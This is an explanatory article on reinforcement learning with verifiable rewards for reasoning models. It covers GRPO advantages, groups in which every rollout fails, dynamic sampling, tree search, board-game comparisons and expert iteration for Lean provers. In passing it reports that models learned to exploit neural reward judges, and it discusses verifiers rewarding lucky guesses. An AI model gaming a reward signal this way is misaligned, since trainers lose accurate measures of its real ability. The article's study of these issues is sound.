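# Reward and training signals for language-model reasoning when correct solutions are rare

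## How models learn from checked answers, and what happens when every answer is wrong

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before it gives an answer. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt, and the trainers adjust the model's weights to make similar attempts more or less likely. The trainers don't need written solutions for the model to copy, but they do need problems, a way to check answers, and a model that gets some of the answers right.

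On a problem far beyond the model's ability, every attempt fails and receives the same score, so the most common training algorithm makes no adjustment. Researchers have tried easier problems, hints, finer-grained scores and training on the failures themselves. These all modify one standard procedure, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on the results of an automatic check. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The *base model* is the model before reinforcement learning begins. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the policy, and a *verifier* is the program or model that decides whether the rollout is correct.

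### One turn of the loop

The trainer picks a batch of problems and samples a group of rollouts for each, commonly eight or sixteen. Sampling is random, so the rollouts for a single problem differ. The verifier then marks them. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods for language models, the problem is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box, a short script extracts the number, and the reward is 1 if the number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the verifier runs the code against unit tests, which are small checks with known results.

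A training algorithm then converts the rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage measures how much better it did than expected. The update changes the weights to make the rollout's tokens more probable in their context if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. The change is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. The trainer then samples new rollouts from the updated policy and repeats the process, often for thousands of steps.

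The 1 or 0 in the primes example is an *outcome reward*, a score for the whole rollout that depends only on where it ended up. Suppose a rollout forgets the prime 17, adds the other seven primes without a slip, and boxes 60. Its outcome reward is 0. A *process reward* would score the steps one by one, marking the list of primes wrong and the six additions right. Working out which steps deserve the blame for the final result is the problem of *credit assignment*, and an algorithm with nothing but the outcome reward makes no attempt at it: the six sound additions get the same downward push as the faulty list. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) counts this among the two main limitations of the standard method. (The other is the failure on unanimous groups.)

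The best-known demonstration of what outcome rewards can achieve is *DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI in January 2025. Its researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the usual fine-tuning on worked demonstrations. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside designated tags. The researchers avoided using neural networks to judge answers or steps, because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in large-scale training. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, counting one attempt per problem.

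DeepSeek-AI began with a model that already had a fair number of successes to reinforce. The model averaged 15.6% on the AIME, and on a problem solved at that rate, all sixteen rollouts fail in only about 7% of groups. The 7% is only a rough guide to what happened in training, because DeepSeek-AI used the AIME for testing rather than training, and the average combines easy problems with very hard ones.

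Training recipes from 2026 keep most of this. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), the reward is still 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) applies the 1-or-0 reward and the group comparison to physics, but omits the format reward and a penalty that DeepSeek-AI had used to keep the policy from drifting too far from a reference copy. The expert models in *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) trained on 64 problems per step, with eight rollouts for each problem. On reasoning problems, the boxed answer had to match the reference character for character, a stricter test than the one in the final evaluation. Such strict matching is a drawback on hard problems, because a rare correct answer in an unexpected notation scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

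### From rewards to advantages

To call a rollout better than expected, an algorithm needs an expectation. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, uses the average of the group instead. If the rewards in a group have mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely they spread around the mean), a rollout with reward r gets the advantage

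A = (r − μ) / σ

and every token in that rollout carries the same number.

If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. The advantages in the group sum to zero. With four successes in eight, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. A lone success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a success on a problem the model solves half the time.

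If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, and the standard deviation is also 0. The formula as written then divides zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage 0. Eight correct answers also give advantages of 0, because every reward equals the mean of 1. In both cases the group contributes nothing to the update, even though generating the eight rollouts took compute.

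Bay and Yearick (2026) prove, in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, that with rewards of 1 and 0, the GRPO update for one problem equals σ multiplied by a contrast between the average correct rollout and the average incorrect one. The proof covers the first update after sampling and leaves out the safeguards that limit step size. σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is 0.5 when half the group succeeds and 0.33 when one rollout in eight does, so a single success in eight still gives two thirds of the maximum. With no successes, σ is 0. As problems get harder, informative groups therefore become rarer, rather than each group becoming gradually less informative.

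Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but do not divide by σ. In these variants, one success in eight counts for 44% of the maximum. Bay and Yearick compared the two rules in a simulation of 6,000 problems. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of problems reached a mean solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. However, each simulated problem had its own one-number policy, so learning on easy problems could not help with hard ones, whereas in a real language model it may.

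Two features of the standard recipe can each reduce the training signal from an all-wrong group to zero. The first is the reward of 0 for a wrong answer. If an algorithm weighted each rollout by its raw reward, a wrong answer with reward 0 would have no effect, while one with a fixed reward of −1 would push the policy away from that answer. The second is the subtraction of the group mean, which cancels this push. If all eight rewards in a group are −1, the mean is also −1 and every advantage is 0. Getting an update from eight failures therefore requires changing both the reward and the baseline, or giving the failures different scores. Bay and Yearick mention an existing variant that compares each rollout with a constant instead of the group mean, so a unanimous group does move the policy. Pushing the policy away from wrong answers may not improve it, however.

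The format reward in *DeepSeek-R1* gives wrong answers different scores, but this hardly helps. If all sixteen answers are wrong and a few rollouts use the tags correctly, the advantages are no longer zero, and the update teaches the model to use the tags.

### How often every rollout fails

The pass rate p of a problem is the probability that a single rollout solves it. If the rollouts are independent, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G.

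| Pass rate | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 64 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Most evaluations of reasoning models report *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of k rollouts solves. If a model solves 20 of 100 problems with one try each, and 45 at least once in eight tries, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@8 is 45%. For the other 55 problems, every answer in the group of eight was wrong.

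Many papers count every group with zero advantage, including those in which the model got everything right, so their figures can overstate how often every answer is wrong. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems whose compilers had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 tries. They calculated that, with groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no update because the answers would be all right or all wrong. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a training run on the MATH dataset, also with groups of eight, in which 58.77% of 16,882 steps gave groups with no spread in their rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. A rise would be expected if the model were mastering its easier problems, so we can infer little about the hard ones from the total.

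A programming case allows a better estimate of how often every answer in a group is wrong. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model of about one billion parameters, on 200 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, with four rollouts per group. It reports that 74% of groups had zero advantage, which includes both all-wrong and all-right groups, and that 83% of rollouts earned a reward of 0. The remaining 26% of groups were mixed, with at most three failures each. If both percentages cover the same groups, mixed groups account for at most 19.5 of the 83 percentage points, so at least 63.5% of all groups were all wrong and at most 10.5% were all right.

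An average pass rate is a poor guide to how many groups will fail completely. If every rollout in that run had had the same 17% chance of success, only 47% of the groups of four would have failed completely. The actual share was higher because successes were concentrated on the easier problems and in the later part of training. Singh and colleagues describe a stretch of about 600 steps in which the reward stayed at zero and learning stalled.

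SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can repair real bugs in public code repositories, is harder still. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 of these bugs, with a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed and 0 otherwise. Verma discusses all-wrong and all-right groups separately and writes that nearly every group in this run consisted of zeros, but doesn't give an exact share. In a later version of the run, about 5% of rollouts passed any test. With groups of eight, a 5% pass rate would leave at least 66% of groups all wrong, and more if the successes were concentrated on a few bugs.

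In the first run, the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens within thirty steps. All-wrong groups cannot have caused this directly, since they produce no update and the training objective contained no other term, so the damage must have come through the few groups with some success in them. Verma then tried five more versions, changing one thing each time, and the last stayed stable for 146 steps. It gave partial rewards for actions such as issuing commands and producing an edit, so failed attempts received different scores. The model became more active but did not repair more bugs. These runs do not isolate the effect of the missing signal, because they are one practitioner's work on a small budget and Verma attributes the results partly to the size of the model and the small number of problems.

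A model can still learn when a high share of its training steps earn no reward. Verma also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where 70% of the steps showed zero reward. He was about to stop the run when he noticed that the model was learning steadily on the steps with groups that mixed right and wrong answers. In his earlier attempt, on a task the base model could not do at all, the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with only wrong answers at a checkpoint and the model's relative performance there. This is weak evidence about causes, since a weaker model will fail on more problems regardless of the training signal.

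A second difficulty with rare successes is that the verifier may be wrong about them. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) works through the case of eight correct rollouts and a grader with a 2% chance of reversing each verdict. About 15% of such groups would contain a false failure, and a single wrongly failed rollout gets an advantage of −2.47, while each of the other seven gets +0.35. (These figures differ slightly from 2.65 and 0.38 because the calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight.) On hard problems, false successes do more harm than false failures. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a group of eight contains a real success 0.8% of the time. A verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers, perhaps because the model guessed a small integer, would find a false success in about 15% of groups. The policy would then receive nearly twenty strong updates towards a lucky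 guess for every update towards a solution. Exact checks on mathematics may well have an error rate below 2%, but at this pass rate even 0.1% would make false successes as common as real ones.

### Throwing the uninformative groups away

The usual response is to discard every group in which all rollouts are right or all are wrong. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced this rule as *dynamic sampling*. The trainer keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full, so the same number of problems contributes to each update. Without the rule, that number shrinks as training continues, and the updates get noisier.

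Yu and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tested dynamic sampling on Qwen2.5-32B with 16 rollouts per problem. Plain GRPO reached 30% on the 2024 AIME. Four other changes brought the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest single gain. Because the team added the changes cumulatively, the eight-point gain shows the effect of dynamic sampling only in a system that already had the other four. The rewards were +1 and −1, but dynamic sampling was still needed because subtracting the group's mean reward turns a group of −1s into zeros.

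By their account, the extra sampling did not lengthen training much, because a few very long rollouts dominate the time it takes to generate a batch and the model needed fewer steps to reach the same score. This depends on having plenty of moderately difficult problems. At a pass rate of 1%, only about one group of eight in thirteen contains a success, so training on such problems would take around a hundred rollouts for every group kept. At 0.1%, it would take about a thousand. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that the filter acts only after the rollouts have finished, so it doesn't save the computation used to generate them. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, dynamic sampling learned faster than the other rules but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

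Filtering also reduces training on hard problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that when every problem has the same group size, the filter almost always removes those with a low pass rate, and training concentrates on problems with middling pass rates. The batch looks healthy even though the hard problems are gone. With Verma's 280 bugs, there would have been very few others to replace the ones removed.

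*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a subtler objection to filtering out all-wrong groups. On a hard problem, a correct rollout is nearly always in a mixed group, because most of the other rollouts fail, so filtering hardly changes its average advantage. A wrong rollout is usually in an all-wrong group, where its advantage is zero, so removing those groups raises the average penalty for wrong rollouts, by a factor of about fifteen for groups of eight at a 1% pass rate. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen more than it learns to repeat the rare right ones. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion seems too strong, because the bonuses and penalties within each remaining group still cancel, exactly as they would without filtering. In a group with one correct answer, for example, the bonus is +2.65 and the seven penalties are −0.38 each.

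*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a small comparison, found no benefit from dynamic sampling. With groups of eight, accuracy peaked around step 75 and was then higher without dynamic sampling than with it. The rule Yu and colleagues define keeps or drops whole groups, which does not fit the paper's explanation that the filter can remove the correct responses to a problem and leave the inferior ones to compete. The result may reflect a different implementation, or a smaller model and dataset, but it is still a reason not to expect an eight-point gain everywhere.

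*Reinforce-Ada* proposes spending more rollouts on harder problems instead of dropping them. This works only while the rollout budget is large enough. A 50% chance of at least one success requires 69 rollouts per problem at each step if the pass rate is 1%, and 693 if it is 0.1%. In Big-Math, 4% of the problems had no success in 64 tries. Some of these may have a pass rate above zero, since a problem with a 1% pass rate fails 64 times in a row more often than not. If the pass rate is zero, no number of rollouts will produce a success.

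## How narrow the set of useful steps is in chess, Go and mathematics

Reinforcement learning had its best-known earlier successes in board games. Silver, Nham and colleagues (2016) described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a human professional at full-sized Go. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. One possible reason language models struggle with mathematics is that it offers fewer useful steps at each point than these games do. A chess player usually has several reasonable moves, while a half-finished proof may have only one continuation that works. Whether mathematics is narrower in this sense depends on which steps one counts.

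### Allowed, valid and useful steps

A step is allowed if the rules of the game or proof system permit it, and valid if it follows logically from what came before. It is useful if the player or model can still reach a win or a solution afterwards within the remaining budget of moves, tokens or attempts. The claim that mathematics is narrow is about useful steps, so counting allowed or valid steps does not settle it.

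In one chess ending, White has a king on f6 and a pawn on e6, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's move. White has six legal moves, and only one is useful to a player who needs to win. Pushing the pawn to e7 wins because Black's king has to go to d7, White's king then goes to f7, and Black can no longer stop the pawn from promoting. The other five moves are king moves, and after any of them Black can hold a draw.

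A valid step in a proof can still be useless. In Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs, users write commands called tactics, each of which transforms the current goal. Lean rejects any tactic that does not apply. Suppose the goal is to prove that either 2 + 2 = 5 or 2 + 2 = 4. The tactic "left" replaces this goal with its first half, 2 + 2 = 5. Lean accepts the tactic because proving either half would be enough, but the new goal is false, so no further tactic can prove it.

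When a model reasons in ordinary text, a step can be useful without being valid. The model can guess a pattern from three small cases, or make a mistake and correct it a page later. The rollout still receives the outcome reward if its final answer is right.

The Andrews–Curtis conjecture, a long-standing problem in group theory, shows why the definition has to include a budget. Mathematicians can describe a group by a list of generators and a list of equations between them. The conjecture is that any description of the simplest possible group with as many equations as generators can be reduced to a standard form using a few kinds of move, such as multiplying one equation by another. Searching for such a reduction is a one-player game in which every move is valid and the player can undo it, so no move can make a solvable position unsolvable.

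The Andrews–Curtis game is nevertheless extremely hard. Professional chess games typically last 30 to 40 moves, and the longest on record took 269. Researchers who applied reinforcement learning to the Andrews–Curtis game estimate that its shortest winning sequences may be many orders of magnitude longer than a chess game, so an agent almost never receives a reward. They did settle one proposed counterexample, due to Akbulut and Kirby, which direct methods had failed to resolve for 39 years. They showed that it reduces to the standard form under a slightly more permissive version of the rules.

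A chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes as it works through a problem, resembles the Andrews–Curtis game more than chess, because the model can always write that it will start again, whereas a pawn cannot move backwards. While tokens remain, hardly any step makes the answer strictly unreachable. The practical measure of a step is therefore the probability that the current policy will finish correctly from that point. This probability changes with every update to the policy, whereas the value of a chess position under perfect play does not depend on who is playing.

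### How many options there are

| | Options at each step | Evidence that a step is useful | Recovery from a mistake | Result of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 35 legal moves | an engine can score every move | the opponent may also err | win, loss or draw |
| Go | about 250 legal moves | an engine can score every move | the opponent may also err | nearly always a win or a loss |
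| Lean proof | unlimited tactics | Lean confirms that a step is valid, not that it helps | a search can return to an earlier goal, but one bad step ruins a submitted proof | on hard statements, nearly always failure |
| Free text | any token | repeated sampling from that point | the model can backtrack | on hard problems, nearly always failure |

The figures for chess and Go come from Silver and colleagues, who estimate that a game lasts about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go, counting both players' moves. That gives roughly 35^80, or 10^123, possible sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go, too many for any program to examine. AlphaGo used one neural network to propose promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it could ignore most moves and stop searching most lines of play early.

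In formal mathematics, the number of possible steps is unlimited. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) names this as one of two main obstacles to applying the methods of board games to proofs, along with the lack of an opponent. A tactic can contain a mathematical expression that the prover has to invent. To prove that some prime is larger than 1,000, for example, the prover must supply one, such as 1,009. The prover can also introduce its own lemma mid-proof, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

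A prover can search an infinite set of possible tactics by sampling from it. Following earlier work, Polu and colleagues sampled tactics from a language model, and their search tried only eight at each goal, fewer than the number of legal moves in a typical chess position. The search's success depends on how often one of the eight is useful, which depends on the policy. The set of useful tactics may also be infinite, as in the example, where infinitely many primes would work.

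The same holds for free text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible texts of 500 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. Correct solutions are a tiny share of these texts, but there are still many of them. A solution with fifty places where either of two wordings would do has 2^50 versions, about a thousand trillion. The raw count greatly overstates the difficulty, because a policy can produce any correct text and a trained language model gives almost no probability to gibberish.

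A better comparison would use the share of steps that keep success in reach. In chess, an engine can measure this share in each position by evaluating every legal move. *Reasoning Through Chess* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) used such evaluations to train a language model. The reward depended on the chosen move's rank among the legal moves, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. But a move's rank doesn't show how many moves keep success in reach. In the pawn ending above, the second-best of the six moves would score 0.8 on an evenly spaced scale even though it gives up the win.

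Free text has no engine like those for chess and Go. Researchers can instead stop a solution partway, let the model finish it many times, and count the correct answers. This estimates how promising a step is for that model, and it covers only steps the model tends to write. It does not measure what share of all possible steps would work, so the results cannot be compared directly with the figure of one move in six.

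### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a solution takes twenty steps, and the policy gets each one right with probability 0.8. If the steps are independent and any error ruins the solution, the policy succeeds with probability 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. A group of eight rollouts would then contain no correct solution 91% of the time. Raising the probability for each step to 0.9 raises the success rate to 12% and cuts the share of groups with no correct solution to 35%.

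Both assumptions behind this calculation are doubtful, though people often use it to argue that long reasoning must fail. If the policy notices and repairs half of its errors, the effective success rate of each step rises from 80% to 90%. That change alone would raise the overall success rate from 1.2% to 12%.

Whether errors are independent matters even more, because an accuracy of 80% per step is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 80%. If 80% of rollouts choose a sound method and get every step right, while the other 20% choose a bad method and get every step wrong, 80% of rollouts succeed. If every rollout instead has exactly four errors in 20 steps, none succeeds.

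In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) measured what each step contributes by cutting solutions off after it, having the model complete them repeatedly, and recording how often the answer was correct. In one example, the model had to find a/b given that (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is a purely imaginary number. Starting from scratch, it succeeded 40% of the time. The success rate was still 40% after an opening sentence that only announced the expansion. It rose to 100% once the model had written the expansion correctly, and stayed there for the remaining three steps. If all five steps had been equally hard, the rate would have climbed from 40% through 48%, 58%, 69% and 83% to 100%.

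As in the example, most steps hardly changed the chance of success when models with 7 billion and 1.1 billion parameters solved problems from the MATH dataset. A step can have little effect because the solution is already almost certain to succeed or fail, or because the step is padding. The results therefore show that few steps decide the outcome, but they don't show how many alternatives would have worked at those steps.

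Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, likewise estimated the chance of success at different points in solutions to 2024 AIME problems, sampling 128 continuations from each point. They examined correct rollouts from six models, using only problems that each model did not always solve. Depending on the model, the chance of success rose sharply at some point in 36% to 62% of these rollouts and fell sharply in 5% to 41%. It climbed more or less steadily in only 15% to 45%. They conclude that a few key steps account for most of the difficulty.

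Sharp falls in the chance of success are more informative than rises. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, averaged over rollouts that end correctly, the chance of success never decreases from one token to the next. Selecting only those rollouts therefore guarantees some upward movement, whereas a sharp fall followed by a correct answer is a real recovery. In one case, a model with 7 billion parameters followed an approach that led nowhere, then noticed that the problem was symmetric in x and y and found the root of a cubic equation. Because they left out the rollouts that ended wrongly, their percentages don't show how often models fail to recover from such falls.

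Even a key step may have substitutes. Bachmann and colleagues use a problem from the 1989 AIME that asks for the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1. The identity n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)² makes the problem easy, because setting n = 28 gives 869. But someone who never thinks of the identity can multiply the numbers out, get 755,161, and take the square root by hand.

A chess player can recover from a mistake if the opponent also makes one. If White spoils the pawn ending by moving the king to e5, Black has three legal replies, and White still wins after two of them. A reasoning model has no opponent to make mistakes for it, but it can recheck its own work. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished model learned to check its steps and try other approaches on hard problems, but still sometimes got stuck on a wrong line of thought. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 79.8% of problems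 with one attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. The AIME has 30 problems, so it failed all 64 attempts on three of them, which would rarely happen if its errors were random slips.

During the search for a formal proof, a rejected tactic uses up one attempt, and the prover can return to an earlier goal. Once the proof is submitted, however, Lean rejects all of it if any step is invalid. Checking every step therefore rules out the lucky guesses that pass a final-answer check, but it also makes successes even rarer.

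### Tree search in games and in text

In the twenty-step example, if a reliable judge of partial solutions checked each step as soon as the model wrote it, the model could retry only the steps that failed. It would then need 25 steps on average to get twenty right, compared with about 87 complete rollouts to get one success without the judge. Lean provides only part of this benefit, because it detects invalid steps but accepts valid steps that don't help.

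AlphaGo used a value network to estimate the winner from a position, and Monte Carlo tree search used these estimates to choose which moves to explore. The search builds a tree of positions. It repeatedly follows promising moves down the tree, adds a new position at the end, evaluates it, and passes the result back to the positions above. Later visits concentrate on the moves with good results. AlphaZero also trained its policy on the results of the search, so each round of search started from a stronger policy.

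DeepSeek-AI tried to do the same with text and gave up. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the researchers prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged steps, searched over those steps using a value model, and trained both models on the answers the search found. The paper gives two reasons for the failure. First, the space of possible texts grows far faster than the space of chess positions, so the researchers limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, and it got stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, they could not train a value model accurate enough to guide each step. AlphaGo had depended on a value model that kept improving, but theirs did not keep improving.

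They also say that their failure does not prove the approach unworkable, and that tree search with a value model trained beforehand can help a finished model answer questions. They report no scores for these experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how close they came to succeeding.

Measurements by Kazemnejad and colleagues support the second reason. They gave a value network of the kind used in Proximal Policy Optimization five possible next steps from the same point in a solution. For most of the training run, it picked the best step hardly more often than the 20% expected by chance. Estimates made by completing the solution several times identified the best step much more reliably. In their experiments, then, the weak part was the learned network, since a step's value could be estimated well with more computation.

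In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ran a tree search during training without a learned value model, an approach that is easier to trust but takes more compute. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already gone through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. From a large set of mathematics problems, they kept those with a success rate below 25% in four rollouts, meaning that all four failed, so ordinary GRPO could learn nothing from them.

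For each problem, the search samples several possible next steps, chooses where to continue, and repeats this until some branches reach an answer or the maximum depth. The verifier gives +1 to a correct ending and −1 to a wrong or unfinished one. The search then passes these scores back along the branch, weighting later steps more, so different steps in one solution can receive different advantages. If a round of search finds no correct ending, it passes back the score of the wrong solution in which the model was most confident. Once the search has solved a problem, the trainer stores the solution and can reuse it without searching again.

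The first version lowered the model's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 61.70% to 60.27%. Wu and colleagues then changed how scores from failed branches affect steps that also lead to correct answers, gave steps individual scores, adjusted the normalisation, and let the search compare unfinished branches across the whole tree. The final average was 62.95%. Ordinary training reached 61.78% with about the same computing time (some 330 GPU hours) and only 62.02% with 1,883 GPU hours.

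The last change, a new selection rule, also helped the search find solutions. On 1,200 extremely hard problems, the average reward rose from −0.82 with the standard rule to −0.65 with the new one. With rewards of +1 and −1, that is an increase from about 9% correct to about 17%. Building a single tree took around 18 minutes with the new rule, compared with nearly 20 with the standard one.

*DeepSearch* shows that tree search can help in training, though the gain was only 1.25 points on a small model. The drop in the first version is what one would expect from DeepSeek-AI's experience, where a direct transfer of the method also failed. Wu and colleagues avoided the difficulty of training a value model by using answers from the verifier instead, which only works if the search reaches a correct answer often enough.

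Chess helps examine DeepSeek-AI's other reason, the size of the search space. A language model playing chess still reasons in free text, but it chooses from a few dozen moves, and an engine can grade each one. If the number of possible actions were the main obstacle, chess should be an easy case.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct played chess too poorly for reinforcement learning to start from it directly. They first fine-tuned it on chess data, 120 million tokens in the best version, much of it best moves and best sequences of moves. Reinforcement learning then made good moves more frequent and bad ones rarer. The resulting model beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, on several chess tests, but did poorly in complete games against OpenAI's o3. They suspect this was because the training data contained too few opening positions.

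They also created training texts that spelled out a tree search in words, with lines of play, evaluations and discarded branches, but these worked less well than examples of another model's successful answers. A neural network of this type can learn chess. Dionisopoulos and colleagues note that a specialised network of 270 million parameters reached grandmaster strength without search by learning to evaluate positions. Their own model, though, did not start with a policy that played reasonable moves, and neither a small set of moves nor a graded reward made up for that.

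*DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar dependence on the starting model in mathematics. In early experiments, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME for models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, while larger models improved substantially. Size is not a strict requirement, since another 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally fine-tuned counterpart.

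### The missing opponent

Board games also allow self-play, an advantage that doesn't depend on the number of good moves. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. When two equal players meet and a draw is impossible, one of them wins however badly both play, so a random player gets as many wins in self-play as a champion does.

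Information theory puts a number on the difference. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. An even game gives 1 bit, the maximum for a result with two outcomes. A problem with a pass rate of 10% gives 0.47 bits per attempt, one with a pass rate of 1% gives 0.08, and one with a pass rate of 0.1% gives 0.011. At that last rate, it takes about 88 attempts to obtain as much information as a single even game provides. Draws reduce the advantage. If 90% of games are drawn and the rest split evenly, the result carries 0.57 bits.

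These figures are upper limits on how much a player can learn from the result. A single bit covers all of a player's moves in the game, so credit assignment is a problem in chess as well. A win over a copy also doesn't guarantee progress. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-play can settle on inferior strategies and may need enormous amounts of computation. In some games, strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a player can keep defeating its latest opponent without getting better overall. The correctness of a proof, by contrast, does not depend on what the next version of the prover does.

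Self-play also keeps the difficulty matched to the player's skill. The opponent is a copy of the player that improves along with it, so the odds of winning stay close to even. The problems in a mathematics dataset do not change, so during training the model's pass rate rises towards 100% on the problems within its reach and stays at zero on the rest.

In *Designing Game of Theorems*, Nagashima (2019) responds to researchers who hoped that theorem proving could repeat AlphaGo's success. He agrees that both activities have exact rules and that a program can check the result, but he points out that theorems can involve abstractions and statements about all objects of some kind, which the scoring of a Go game cannot express. Theorem proving also provides less data to learn from. The main archive of proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle held about 100,000 lemmas at the time, which is little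 by the standards of machine learning. This is partly because mathematicians prefer general statements, so one theorem replaces many special cases that could have served as training examples.

Theorem proving is also not a two-player game, and Nagashima explains why turning it into a race would not be enough. Suppose two provers compete to prove the most theorems from a set of 100 known ones plus Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They would improve until both could prove all 100. Neither would prove Goldbach's conjecture, so every match would end in a draw and learning would stop, as it does with an all-wrong group.

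His proposed game therefore has the provers create the intermediate problems. Two variants of a prover each search for a proof of the target. They will probably fail, but each will prove some smaller goals during its search, and the search provides an estimate of how important each one is. The two then exchange their proved goals, without the proofs, and try to prove each other's. The variant that collects more value wins, and the program makes new variants of the winner for the next match.

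Nagashima presented this as an early design, without experiments. Its weak point is the estimate of importance, which comes from provers that cannot prove the target and so is based on little evidence about what a proof would need. The provers could become very good at proving goals that don't help prove the target, which is the problem of valid but useless steps applied to whole theorems.

Polu and colleagues argue that self-play helps mainly by creating a curriculum, since the opponents get stronger as the player does. A prover faced with a statement that is far too hard has no obvious way to generate easier ones to try first. The researchers trained the prover without an opponent and supplied the easier statements themselves, with no proofs attached.

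## Formal provers that learn from easier statements

Polu and colleagues trained their prover by *expert iteration*, a loop that searches for proofs, trains the model on the proofs it finds, and searches again with the improved model. Instead of the opponent used in self-play, the loop needs statements of varied difficulty, including some the prover can already prove and others that are slightly too hard for it.

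### One round of the loop

The prover was a language model with 774 million parameters. After pretraining on web text and mathematics, it learned to write tactics by training on the human-written proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics.

Each attempt at a statement was a *best-first search*. The program kept a list of all the goals it had reached, ranked by the model's estimate of how short the remaining proof would be. It repeatedly expanded the most promising goal by sampling eight tactics from the model, running them in Lean, and adding the resulting goals to the list. The search stopped when it found a proof or had expanded 512 goals, so one attempt could try up to 4,096 tactics.

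In each round of the first experiment, the model attempted each of about 25,000 mathlib statements once. The researchers discarded the failed searches and added the steps of the successful proofs to a growing collection, together with the human proofs. They removed duplicates across all rounds, which they found important for keeping the loop stable. They trained each new model on the whole collection, always beginning from the same starting model.

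If every search for a statement's proof fails, that statement provides no training signal, like an all-wrong group in GRPO. Expert iteration learns from the statements it has proved and relies on the improvement carrying over to the rest.

Over eight rounds of retraining, the share of held-out mathlib statements that the prover could prove in one attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. On the training statements, the number of proofs found rose from 17,390 to 19,476, and their average length fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0. By the end, more than 90% of the prover's training data came from its own searches. But the prover could already prove two thirds of these statements at the start, so the experiment is weak evidence about problems where success is rare.

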